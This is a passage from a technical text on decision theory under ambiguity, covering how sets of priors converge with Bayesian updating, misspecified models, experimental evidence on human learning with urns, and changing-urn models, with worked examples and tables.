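By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of L(θ*)/L(θ), divided by the number of draws, converges to the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of θ from θ*. This is the average, under θ*, of the log ratio of the probabilities that θ* and θ assign to a draw. It is positive whenever the models differ, so each ratio L(θ)/L(θ*) shrinks to zero exponentially fast. This rate does not depend on the bettor's prior, so the predictions from all the priors converge together.

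The bettor needs one fixed likelihood for each model, meaning that a given mix always gives a given colour the same probability. Someone who allows several likelihoods because they think a signal can be read in several ways may stay in doubt forever.

The priors must also give positive weight to the same models. Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight of zero, so a prior that excludes the frequency 2/3 in the three-ball urn still predicts 1/3 after any number of draws. If the true frequency is 2/3, the gap between this prediction and those of the other priors approaches 1/3.

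Finally, the set of priors must be *compact*, which with finitely many models means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Suppose the set consists of all priors that put some positive weight, however small, on both frequencies. Updating any one of these priors would eventually lead to the truth. But after any number of draws, the set includes priors that started with so little weight on 2/3 that their predictions are still almost exactly 1/3. The set leaves out the limit of these priors, which puts no weight on 2/3. Compactness rules this out because it guarantees that one δ works for the whole set.

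Marinacci's theorem assumes that the true mix is on the list. Marinacci and Massari show that ambiguity can also fade when the true mix is not on the list, in which case the priors converge on a wrong model.

### How fast the caution disappears

A real urn may have many possible mixes, and a biased coin can have any frequency p between 0 and 1. A convenient prior for p is the *Beta distribution* with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1). After k successes in n draws, Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the predicted chance of success is

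(k + a)/(n + a + b).

The prior therefore works like a + b earlier draws, of which a were successes.

Suppose the set contains every Beta(a, b) with a and b between 1 and 3. The prediction rises with a and falls with b, so the lowest prediction, (k + 1)/(n + 4), comes from Beta(1, 3) and the highest, (k + 3)/(n + 4), comes from Beta(3, 1). The width of this range is 2/(n + 4) whatever the draws. The standard error of the observed share shrinks much more slowly as n grows. The table assumes a true frequency of 0.3. The second column shows the range when exactly 30 per cent of the draws are successes, and the last column gives the probability, before drawing, that the range will contain 0.3.

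| Draws | Predictions across the set | Width | Standard error | Probability that the range contains 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 to 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.145 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.298 to 0.317 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.2998 to 0.3018 | 0.0020 | 0.0145 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.29998 to 0.30018 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 | 1.7% |

The range of posterior means shrinks like 1/n, and the standard error like 1/√n. After 1,000 draws, the posterior means differ by at most 0.002, while each posterior for the frequency still has a standard deviation of about 0.014. The expected utility of a bet on one draw depends only on the posterior mean, so it is nearly the same under every prior.

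This matters because the guarantee requires the set to contain the true distribution, which becomes less likely here as data accumulate. The effect also becomes small, however, because the guarantee weakens only by the distance between the true frequency and the range, typically about one standard error. The farmer's range of 0.27 to 0.33 after 1,000 seasons, which came from the sampling error, is thirty times as wide as the range from updating the Beta priors.

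### The theorem for exponential families

The Beta example is a case of a theorem in *When does ambiguity fade away?* (Massari and Newton, 2020). The theorem covers *exponential families*, in which each model has a density of the form exp(θ·x − ψ(θ)) relative to a fixed base measure, where ψ(θ) makes the total probability 1. Coin tosses, draws of several colours, Poisson counts and normal measurements all fit this form. For a coin, θ is ln(p/(1 − p)).

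Massari and Newton assume that the family is *regular*, meaning that the possible values of θ form an open set, and that the set of priors is compact. They also assume that each prior has a continuous density that is strictly positive on every compact set of parameters, so no prior excludes a region in advance. Ambiguity then fades on every sequence of observations for which the maximum likelihood estimate of θ stays bounded. For a coin, this condition means that the share of heads stays away from 0 and 1.

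The proof compares each model with the best-fitting one, whose parameter is the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. In an exponential family,

L(θ) = L(θ̂) exp(−nD(θ̂, θ)),

where D(θ̂, θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of model θ from model θ̂. A prior with density g therefore has a posterior density proportional to g(θ) exp(−nD(θ̂, θ)). Near θ̂, and with a single parameter, D is approximately ½I(θ − θ̂)², where I is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one observation reveals about θ. The exponential factor is thus close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(nI).

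Massari and Newton take a neighbourhood around θ̂ that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. The posterior weight outside it vanishes exponentially fast. Inside it, g is continuous and so almost constant, and it cancels when the posterior is scaled to total 1. This leaves the same bell curve for every prior. Because the estimates are bounded and the set is compact, the approximation holds uniformly, so the largest gap between the posteriors from any two priors goes to zero.

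The next term in this approximation gives the rate. Across the bell curve, g varies slightly, and its slope shifts the posterior mean by about (ln g)′(θ̂)/(nI). The posterior means from two priors therefore differ by order 1/n, while each posterior has a spread of order 1/√n. For a coin, measured in terms of p, I is 1/(p(1 − p)). The slopes of ln g for Beta(3, 1) and Beta(1, 3) are 2/p and −2/(1 − p), which differ by 2/(p(1 − p)). Dividing by nI gives 2/n, in line with the exact width of 2/(n + 4).

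Massari and Newton make no assumption about where the observations come from, and the estimate need not converge. If the share of heads swings between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, all the priors swing with it and still agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### When the choices coincide

Ambiguity never disappears completely after a finite number of draws, but an MEU bettor's choices can match a Bayesian's long before then. Suppose there are finitely many acts, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and under the true model one act f is better than every other by at least a margin m > 0. Once every prior's prediction is within total variation distance ε < m/2 of the truth, any other act g satisfies

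V(f) ≥ E*[u(f)] − ε > E*[u(g)] + ε ≥ V(g),

where E* is the expectation under the true model. The same inequalities hold for each prior taken singly, so the MEU bettor and every Bayesian with a prior in the set choose f. If all the predictions converge to the truth, this happens after finitely many draws with probability 1, and the agreement lasts. The bettor can't know in advance how many draws it will take.

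For example, suppose a bettor with the set of Beta priors above chooses between a known fifty-fifty urn and a bet on white from the unknown urn. The MEU bettor values the bet on white at (k + 1)/(n + 4), which is more than 0.5 only if white leads red by at least three draws. A Bayesian with the prior Beta(2, 2) switches to the unknown urn once white leads by one. If 60 per cent of the balls are white, there is less than a 3 per cent chance that the MEU bettor still prefers the known urn after 100 draws.

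If exactly half the balls are white, neither urn is better and there is no margin. White's lead then returns to zero again and again, and each time the MEU bettor strictly prefers the known urn for either colour, as in Ellsberg's problem. This preference never disappears for good, but it becomes very weak. After n evenly split draws, a bet on either colour is worth 1/(n + 4) less than the same bet on the known urn, a difference of less than 0.01 after 100 draws.

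Learning has a similar effect on the smooth model. Hashidate (2026) notes in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that if the chooser learns which probability model is true, the criterion converges to ordinary expected utility and the parameter that expresses caution drops out.

### Starting from every prior

A bettor who starts with the set of all priors, in order to assume as little as possible, cannot learn from the draws. For every mix, the set contains a prior that puts probability 1 on it, and Bayes' rule leaves that prior unchanged as long as the draws are possible under the mix. After 300 successes in 1,000 draws, one prior still gives success a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.99, so a bet on either colour is still worth almost nothing. Lim and Park's result that updating the set of all distributions returns the same set holds for the same reason.

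Removing the priors that put all their weight on one frequency doesn't help. Suppose the set contains every Beta(a, b) with positive a and b. Beta(1,000,000, 1) gives some weight to every frequency between 0 and 1, yet after the same 1,000 draws its predictive probability of success is 0.9993. A larger a would bring that probability closer to 1. The bettor needs to limit how strongly a prior can outweigh the data.

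The statistician Peter Walley proposed such a limit in the 1990s. Suppose a + b must equal 2 but a can be anything between 0 and 2. Before the first draw, the predictions cover every value between 0 and 1, so the bettor has no opinion about the next colour. After n draws, they run from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2), which is 0.299 to 0.301 in the example. The set isn't compact, because a can be arbitrarily close to 0. Compactness is therefore sufficient for ambiguity to fade, but not necessary. *Learning under unawareness* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2022) also represents a complete lack of information by a maximal family of priors, and inferences there still become more precise with data.

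Another solution is to discard priors that fit the draws badly. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2007) keep a prior only if the probability it gave to the observed draws is at least α times the highest probability given by any prior in the set, where α is a number between 0 and 1. They then apply Bayes' rule to the priors that remain. Suppose the set has one prior for each possible frequency, each certain of that frequency, and α = 0.15. After 300 successes in 1,000 draws, the priors for frequencies from about 0.27 to 0.33 remain. This range is close to the 95 per cent range calculated from the sampling error, and both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The bettor can therefore start with very wide uncertainty and stay cautious for as long as the frequency is imprecisely known.

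### Experiments with people

Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, tested whether people learn in this way. They recruited 84 students at the University of Texas at Austin and used urns with four marbles, each black or white. They drew the *compound* urn at random from several that they had filled in front of the students, so the students could work out the odds. For the *ambiguous* urn, the students saw only that two marbles were already inside, and then watched one black and one white marble go in. Both urns held one, two or three black marbles.

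The students chose between sure amounts from $6 to $30 and a bet that paid $33 if the next marble had a given colour and $5 otherwise. They chose before any draws, after three draws with replacement and after three more. Bland and Rosokha then estimated a *mixture model*, which assumes that each student belongs to one of several types and estimates how common each type is. For each urn, a student could be a Bayesian or follow Epstein and Schneider's rule.

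| How the students learn | Priors: any Beta distribution | Priors: only the three possible mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian for both urns | 60% | 22% |
| Bayesian for the compound urn, multiple priors for the ambiguous urn | 25% | 9% |
| Multiple priors for the compound urn, Bayesian for the ambiguous urn | 6% | 11% |
| Multiple priors for both urns | 9% | 58% |

The estimates depend heavily on which priors the students are assumed to have. If they considered only the three possible mixes, most appear to use multiple priors even for the compound urn. But the data favour the Beta priors by a factor of about 10^68, which suggests that many students did not use what they knew about how the urns were filled. With the Beta priors, about a third of the students use multiple priors for the ambiguous urn, compared with 15 per cent for the compound one.

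For the students who used multiple priors with the ambiguous urn, the average predictions in the initial set spanned 0.66. The typical prior carried as much weight as about 120 earlier draws, so six new draws could hardly move it. Prior-by-prior updating alone would have reduced the span only to about 0.63. These students must therefore have learned mostly by discarding priors, and their estimated α was high, averaging 0.83. After four black and two white draws, a threshold of 0.83 leaves only priors centred between roughly 0.54 and 0.78.

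*Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity* (Moreno and Rosokha, 2016), an earlier experiment in the same style, also found that people update differently for the two kinds of urn. According to Bland and Rosokha, its participants as a group followed Bayes' rule when the odds were known but gave new draws too much weight when the odds were unknown.

Neither experiment shows whether people's ambiguity aversion itself declines as they learn. Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under ambiguity*, studied this by varying how many draws people saw before they bet. They measured beliefs separately from bets to distinguish changes in attitude from changes in what people thought the urn contained. With more draws, people moved closer to ambiguity neutrality, as the theory predicts. In small samples, this shift affected choices about as much as people's departures from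 Bayes' rule did.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*. They told 63 students at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg that an urn held 100 balls, but not that 20 were red, 20 yellow and 60 blue. Each student answered 15 pairs of questions of the following form, with a middle prize of 40 to 80 rand and a top prize of 75 to 150 rand.

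| Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Middle prize | Nothing | Top prize |
| B | Middle prize | Middle prize | Middle prize |
| A′ | Nothing | Nothing | Top prize |
| B′ | Nothing | Middle prize | Middle prize |

Red pays the same under A as under B, and the same under A′ as under B′. By the sure-thing principle, a student who prefers A to B should prefer A′ to B′. After each question, the 31 students in the test group drew a ball, saw its colour and put it back. The other 32 saw no draws.

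The test group learned the proportions fairly well. At the end, its average estimate for blue was 54 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the control group. But its choices didn't become more consistent. On average, 40 per cent of its answers violated the sure-thing principle in the first five rounds and 39 per cent in the last five. In the control group, the share fell from 26 to 14 per cent, although those students received no new information. Nicholls and colleagues call the result puzzling and offer no explanation.

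This result is weaker evidence against fading ambiguity than it first appears. As the students learn the proportions, the four bets turn into lotteries with roughly known odds, and people violate expected utility theory with known odds too. The test group also saw a draw between the two questions of each pair, so some students may have had good reason to change their minds. Nicholls and colleagues assume one draw has little effect. They also point out that any effect should fade over the rounds, which makes the lack of a decline harder to explain.

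Most of the violations were also inconsistent with MEU. Roughly a third of the test group's answers combined A with B′, and fewer than a tenth combined B with A′. B is a sure payment, so an MEU chooser prefers A only if A has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. Since red makes no difference to either comparison, A′ then also has a higher expected utility than B′ under every prior, and therefore a higher minimum, so an MEU chooser who prefers A must also prefer A′. Nicholls and colleagues read the more common pattern as optimism about unknown odds. The rarer pattern is consistent with MEU. It didn't decline with learning either, but there were few such answers.

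### Ambiguity that remains

Zimper and Ma (2017), in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, developed a model to account for these persistent violations. Like Epstein and Schneider, they discard priors that fit badly and update the others, but they use a different test. They score a prior by the average of its models' log-likelihoods,

s(μ) = Σ_θ μ(θ) ln L(θ),

and keep it if s(μ) is at least γ times the highest score in the set. The scores are negative, so a γ above 1 lets worse priors pass. Zimper and Ma call γ a measure of stubbornness.

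They work through an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 have a known colour and the other 60 are divided between two further colours in an unknown way. Suppose the true split is 30 and 30, and the set includes a prior that is certain of each possible split. In the limit of infinitely many draws, the prior that is certain of θ balls of one unknown colour survives if

[⅓ ln(θ/90) + ⅓ ln((60 − θ)/90)] / (⅔ ln ⅓) ≤ γ.

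With γ = 1, only the true split remains. With γ = 1.1, every θ from 17 to 43 remains, and with γ = 1.5, every θ from 6 to 54 remains. At γ = 1.1, a bet on either unknown colour is still worth at most 17/90, or 0.19, while a bet on the known colour is worth 0.33, so Ellsberg's pattern persists however long the bettor samples.

The ambiguity persists because the test becomes more lenient as the evidence grows. Epstein and Schneider compare a prior's likelihood with a fixed fraction of the best one, so a wrong model eventually fails if its likelihood keeps falling relative to the best. The test here instead multiplies a log-likelihood by γ, which raises the likelihood to the power γ. Because the likelihood of a long sequence is already tiny, this lowers the threshold further, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of draws. The likelihood of a model that is not too far from the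 truth can keep falling at that rate relative to the best, and the model will still pass.

The threshold also depends on which terms enter the log-likelihood. The formula leaves out draws of the known colour, which are equally probable under every split and so provide no evidence about it. Including them would make every score more negative and, at γ = 1.1, widen the surviving range to between 15 and 45. The model can explain why violations persist, but because it still ranks acts by MEU, it cannot produce the combination of A with B′ that most of the violating students chose in the experiment that motivated it.

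## When the true model is missing or cannot be identified

In the three-ball urn, the true frequency of white was 2/3, one of the bettor's two candidates. Suppose the bettor keeps the candidates 1/3 and 2/3 and the same two priors, but the urn holds five balls, three of them white. The true frequency is now 3/5, so the true distribution is not among the models the bettor considers. This is called *misspecification*. Marinacci and Massari vary the urn in this way to find out what makes the priors agree.

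A white draw still doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and a red draw still halves them, so

L(2/3)/L(1/3) = 2^(white draws − red draws).

White's lead now grows by one every five draws on average, and the ratio doubles each time it does. If 60 of the first 100 draws are white, the ratio is 2^20, or about a million. Under both priors, the predicted probability of white is then almost exactly 2/3, and the two predictions differ by about two ten-millionths. Little ambiguity remains, but the bettor is confident in a frequency that is too high by 1/15.

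Suppose the bettor can choose between a bet on white and a sure utility of 0.65. Before any draws, the bet's lowest expected utility is 0.50, so the bettor takes the sure utility. After the 100 draws, this minimum is 0.667, so the bettor switches to the bet, as would a Bayesian with either prior. The bet is really worth 0.60, so the bettor has learned to make the worse choice, and further draws will only reinforce the mistake.

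### Why a unique best candidate is enough

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which set the speed of learning in the correctly specified urn, also decides which wrong candidate wins. For a candidate q and the true distribution p, it is

D(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where x runs over the possible observations. For the five-ball urn, the divergence is 0.010 for the candidate 2/3 and 0.148 for 1/3. By the law of large numbers,

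(1/n) ln[L(1/3)/L(2/3)] → D(3/5, 2/3) − D(3/5, 1/3) ≈ −0.139.

This limit is −(1/5) ln 2, which again means a doubling every five draws. Because only the difference between the two divergences matters, a candidate can win quickly even when it is far from the truth, as the first row of the table shows.

| True frequency of white | Divergence of 1/3 | Divergence of 2/3 | Draws for L(2/3)/L(1/3) to double | Long-run value of a bet on white | True value |
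|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.704 | 0.150 | 1.25 | 0.667 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.148 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| 0.51 | 0.066 | 0.052 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.059 | No trend | Does not settle | 0.50 |

For a single prior, Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of one or more parameter values. For independent draws, these are the values with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. If there is only one, the posterior concentrates on it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that a finite number of parameters cannot describe. According to *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026), a model may receive a high posterior probability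 simply because the alternatives are worse.

Marinacci and Massari extend Berk's result to sets of priors and to dependent draws. They call a model θ̂ a *strong maximum likelihood* model on a sequence of draws if, for every model θ, the likelihood ratio L(θ)/L(θ̂) converges to a finite limit. If θ̂ is the only such model, the ratio converges to zero for every other model. Their three theorems assume a finite list of models and a compact set of priors, each giving every model positive weight.

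- *Theorem 1.* Ambiguity fades on a sequence of draws if exactly one strong maximum likelihood model exists on it.
- *Theorem 2.* Ambiguity fades with probability 1 if exactly one model has the smallest average divergence from the truth. The average is the limit of the expected log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model, divided by the number of draws.
- *Theorem 3.* Ambiguity fades with probability 1 if at least one strong maximum likelihood model exists with probability 1 and every observation has a positive true probability after every history.

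The proof of the first theorem repeats the argument for the correctly specified urn, with θ̂ in place of the true model. Once the ratios L(θ)/L(θ̂) go to zero, every posterior concentrates on θ̂. In the correctly specified case, the truth matters only because the likelihoods of the other models go to zero relative to that of the true model.

The second theorem follows from the first, because a model with a uniquely small average divergence is, with probability 1, the only strong maximum likelihood model. The converse can fail when the log-likelihood ratio between two models grows only like √n. Divided by n, the ratio goes to zero, so the models tie on average divergence even though only one of them is a strong maximum likelihood model.

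The third theorem allows ties between models whose predictions converge. Suppose one model predicts white with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k white draws out of n, and the other with probability (k + 2)/(n + 4). If the true frequency is 3/5, the ratio of the second model's likelihood to the first's converges to 1.44, so the models tie. Ambiguity still fades because both predictions converge to 3/5.

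### When no candidate wins

If exactly half the balls are white, 1/3 and 2/3 are equally far from the truth. The share of white draws then keeps returning to exactly half. Each time it does, the two priors return to their initial predictions of 1/2 and 7/12, so ambiguity never fades permanently.

Even so, the bettor usually stops being cautious. After 10,000 draws, white is ahead or behind by about 80 on average, and there is only about a 4 per cent chance that the two priors' predictions differ by more than 0.01. Both priors usually put nearly all their weight on the same wrong candidate, although which one it is changes from time to time. When the candidate is 2/3, MEU values a bet on white at about 0.667, although the bet is worth 0.50.

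*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar example with a single Bayesian, who considers only two values for a coin's frequency of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between them by four. After 100 tosses, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the Bayesian favours one value by at least a million to one, although the two are equally far from the truth.

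Exact ties are rare when the models treat draws as independent. With the candidates 1/3 and 2/3, a tie occurs only if the true frequency is exactly 1/2. But Marinacci and Massari hesitate to conclude that ambiguity usually fades in practice, because real models and parameters are not chosen at random. They point to stock returns, where no statistical test has singled out one of the competing models despite abundant data.

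A tie can also arise because the draws are not independent. Suppose someone secretly changes the urn before each draw so that the colours alternate, starting with white. After every even number of draws, the two likelihoods are equal and the predictions are again 1/2 and 7/12. After every odd number, the predictions are 0.556 and 0.619, so MEU gives a bet on white a value of 0.556, although the next ball is certain to be red.

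This problem would remain even if the priors agreed. If the colours repeat in the order white, white, red, the share of white converges to 2/3 and both priors, once updated, concentrate on that candidate. This is the correct long-run frequency, but before every red ball MEU still values a losing bet on white at almost 2/3, because none of the candidates can represent the order of the colours.

In another scenario, the disagreement lasts because some colours are never drawn. A bettor believes an urn holds white, red and green balls in one of two mixes.

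| Model | White | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

One prior gives the first model a weight of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7. If every draw is white, both models always have the same likelihood, so neither prior changes. The predicted probability of red remains 0.2 under one prior and 0.3 under the other, so the ambiguity lasts. Both models are strong maximum likelihood models, but the third theorem doesn't apply because red and green have a true probability of zero. The lowest expected utility of a bet on red stays at 0.2, which is too high because the bet never wins.

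### Data that cannot separate the priors

A run of red draws would have distinguished those two models. But under *partial identification*, even unlimited data from the source would not determine the quantity that matters, because several of its values imply the same distribution of data. Those values form an *identified set*.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a regulator must approve or reject a policy for a target population, using a study of a different population. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2. The effect in the target population may differ by up to 1, so it lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The study's result is either favourable or unfavourable, and it indicates the correct sign with probability r ≥ 1/2. The utility of approval is the effect in the target population, and the utility of rejection is 0.

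The set of priors contains every distribution that gives each of the two intervals a probability of 1/2. All these priors predict a favourable result with probability 1/2, so the result cannot favour one prior over another. After a favourable result, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the upper interval to r but leaves the distribution within each interval unchanged. The expected effect then ranges from

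r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−3) = 4r − 3 to r × 3 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 4r − 1.

| r | Lowest expected effect | Highest expected effect | MEU choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Reject |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | Reject |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | Approve |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Approve |

The range is 2 wide, however reliable the study is. A Bayesian who assumes that the effect is the same in both populations expects 4r − 2 and approves whenever r is above 1/2, while an MEU regulator requires r to be above 3/4. If the two effects could differ by as much as 3, even a perfectly reliable favourable study would leave a range from −1 to 5. The MEU regulator would then reject the policy however reliable the study was, while the Bayesian would still approve it whenever r was above 1/2.

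The priors agree completely about the study data, so there is no ambiguity in Marinacci and Massari's sense, which concerns predictions of the next observation. Ambiguity about the target population remains. In terms of distribution shift, even perfect knowledge of the source distribution does not determine how far the target differs from it.

The guarantee holds because this ambiguity remains. If the two effects really differ by at most 1, the lowest expected effect after a perfectly reliable study cannot exceed the true effect. But the regulator has to get the limit of 1 from another source, because no result from the study population can test it.

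Restricting the priors further can cause a different problem. Suppose the regulator also requires the expected effect in the target population to be zero before the study. The average effects within the two intervals must then be −t and t, for some t between 1 and 3. Approving the policy regardless of the result has an expected utility of 0 under every such prior. If the study is perfectly reliable, the lowest expected utility of approval is 1 after a favourable result (at t = 1) and −3 after an unfavourable one (at t = 3). Each result has a probability of 1/2, so these two values average −1 rather than 0.

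The regulator has in effect combined t = 1 after one result with t = 3 after the other, which no prior in the set allows. Lim proves that the updated sets average back to the original set exactly when the priors' distributions within the different identified sets can vary independently, and recommends taking the minimum after seeing the data only when this condition holds. The restriction to an average effect of zero violates the condition, although it looks harmless.

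### The guarantee after the set has shrunk

When every posterior concentrates on the same wrong model, the set of predictions shrinks to that model and no longer contains the target distribution. The lowest expected utility over the set is then no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the true expected utility. MEU can overvalue a bet by as much as the total variation distance between the model and the target. In the five-ball urn, it overvalues the bet on white by this full distance, 1/15.

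The error can make the chooser worse off than not betting. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, considers someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out earns 0. The candidates for the probability of heads are 0.9 and 0.4, and the truth is 0.6. Since 0.4 has the smaller divergence from the truth (0.081 against 0.311), a Bayesian settles on it, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. An MEU chooser who updates a compact set of positive priors also settles on 0.4 and bets on tails, expecting to gain 0.2 per toss.

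The chooser would have done better to keep both candidates and take the minimum over them at every toss. A bet on heads would then be worth −0.2 and a bet on tails −0.8, so the chooser would stay out. Neither candidate is correct, but one mixture of them gives heads its true probability of 0.6, and adding mixtures to the set doesn't change the minimum value of either bet. The guarantee therefore holds before learning. It is lost when Bayes' rule discards 0.9, because the true probability is then outside the range.

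Epstein and Schneider's rule for discarding priors does not prevent this, because it compares each prior only with the best one in the set. Testing how well the best candidate fits the data can reveal the problem. If 600 of 1,000 draws from the five-ball urn are white, the count is about four and a half standard deviations below what the candidate 2/3 predicts. The bettor can then replace the list of candidates with a range around the observed share, which works if the draws are independent. The bettor would also have to test for patterns over time if the colours alternated or repeated in a fixed order.

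### Penalizing distance from every candidate

A chooser can also allow for a faulty list in the decision rule itself. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of *structured* models, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation. They let the minimum run over every probability distribution p, but add a penalty for distance from Q:

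V(f) = min over all p of {E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q)}.

The penalty c(p, q) is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so a distribution far from every candidate lowers V only if the act does very badly under it. The most tractable version, which Hansen and Sargent proposed earlier, sets c(p, q) = λD(p, q), with λ > 0. A smaller λ expresses more fear of misspecification. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that V(f) can then be calculated from the candidates alone:

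V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

As λ grows, V(f) approaches the lowest expected utility over Q. They therefore interpret MEU over Q as the decision rule of someone who is averse to ambiguity about which candidate is right but not worried that all of them may be wrong.

As with variational preferences, the penalty gives a guarantee that covers distributions outside Q. The true expected utility is at least V(f) − λD, where D is the divergence of the nearest candidate from the truth. The table applies this bound to a bet on white when the bettor has settled on 2/3 but the true frequency is 3/5.

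| λ | V of the bet on white | Guaranteed expected utility | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.430 | 0.425 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.537 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.644 | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| 50 | 0.664 | 0.179 | 0.600 |

With λ = 5, the bettor would correctly prefer the sure utility of 0.65. With λ = 1, they would also mistakenly turn down the bet for a sure 0.58. The bettor cannot calculate the guaranteed utility without knowing how far the truth is from the nearest candidate, and a large distance makes the guarantee useless. When the colours repeat in a fixed order and the next ball is certain to be red, the divergence of the candidate 2/3 is ln 3, or about 1.10. With λ = 1, the guaranteed utility is then below zero, so the bettor learns nothing from it. The criterion also ignores any event that has probability zero under every candidate.

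Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive their criterion from two rankings, as Gilboa and colleagues did for MEU. The first ranks one act above another only if it does at least as well for every candidate after allowing for misspecification. This ranking is incomplete, and the second again uses caution to turn it into a choice. The main change is that certainty-independence is weakened. Under the original axiom, halving an act's utility in every state halves its value. With λ = 1, however, a bet on white that pays a utility of 0.5 is worth 0.304, more than half the 0.547 it is worth when it pays 1, because the fear of misspecification matters less when the stakes are smaller. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that keeping the original axiom would reduce their criterion to MEU over Q.

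Their criterion takes λ as given. Lanzani lets the data determine it, in a version of the criterion that averages over the candidates with Bayesian weights. The chooser sets λ = c/G, where c is a constant and G is the average log-likelihood ratio between the best fit in a much wider class of distributions and the best candidate. A poor fit by the candidates therefore lowers λ and makes the chooser more cautious. In the betting example, G converges to 0.081, the divergence of the candidate 0.4. If c is below 0.2, betting on tails then has a negative value and the chooser stays out. If 0.6 were among the candidates, G would go to zero and the chooser would eventually bet on heads.

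Lanzani proves that a suitable c achieves two aims when a continuity condition holds and the same candidate fits best whatever the chooser does. First, the long-run average payoff is at least what the chooser could guarantee whatever the outcome, minus any chosen margin. Second, that payoff is close to the best achievable if some candidate is close enough to the truth. In some problems, a chooser who always reacts to poor fit more strongly or more weakly than this rule prescribes misses at least one aim. The right value of c depends on the decision problem.

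## Urns that change between draws

Until now, the bettor has nearly always sampled from the same urn that decides the bet. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, consider an urn that is refilled before every draw. They compare three ways of filling urns with five balls, each black or white. In all three, a fair coin toss decides the colour of one ball, the *coin ball*, and the bettor doesn't see the result. The three ways differ in the other four balls.

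- *Known odds.* Two of the other balls are black and two are white.
- *Fixed urn.* The bettor knows only that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. The same urn serves for every draw.
- *Changing urns.* The coin ball keeps its colour throughout, but a new administrator replaces the other four before each draw. The administrators don't know what happened earlier, and their only instruction is to include at least one ball of each colour.

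The changing urns are a simple case of distribution shift, with the earlier urns as the source and the next urn as the target. All the urns share a coin ball, and beyond that the bettor knows only the limits on what an administrator may do.

Let λ be the number of black balls among the other four. If c is the probability that the coin ball is black, the next draw is black with probability (λ + c)/5. Before any draws, c is 1/2 and λ can be 1, 2 or 3, so the probability of black lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for both the fixed and the changing urns. The table shows what a bet on black is worth to an MEU bettor.

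| Draws so far | Known odds | Fixed urn | Changing urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One black | 0.52 | 0.333 | 0.314 |
| Very many, 60% black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

After one black draw from the fixed urn, the worst case is λ = 1. The draw then raises c to 2/3, and the bet is worth (1 + 2/3)/5 = 1/3. With changing urns, a worse case is possible. The first administrator may have used three black balls, and the next may use only one. The black draw is then weaker evidence about the coin ball, so c is only 4/7 and the bet is worth (1 + 4/7)/5 = 11/35, or about 0.314.

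Ambiguity fades over repeated draws from a fixed urn, as before, but it lasts when the urns change, because even a bettor who is certain about the coin ball has learned nothing about the next administrator.

### The learnable part and the rest

The model divides the world into a part that stays the same and a part that may change with each draw. A *parameter* θ describes the constant part, which the bettor tries to learn. Here θ is the colour of the coin ball, B or W. The bettor has a set of priors over θ, which in this example contains only the fifty-fifty prior from the coin toss.

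A *likelihood* ℓ states how probable each draw is for each value of θ. The changing part is a set L of likelihoods, any of which may apply to the next draw. For the changing urns, each λ gives one likelihood:

ℓ(black | B) = (λ + 1)/5 and ℓ(black | W) = λ/5.

The bettor allows every λ from 1 to 3, including fractions, which stand for an average over uncertain numbers of balls.

If M_t is the set of posteriors for θ after t draws, the bettor's predictions for the next draw form the *one-step-ahead set*

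P_t = {Σ_θ μ(θ) ℓ(· | θ) : μ in M_t, ℓ in L}.

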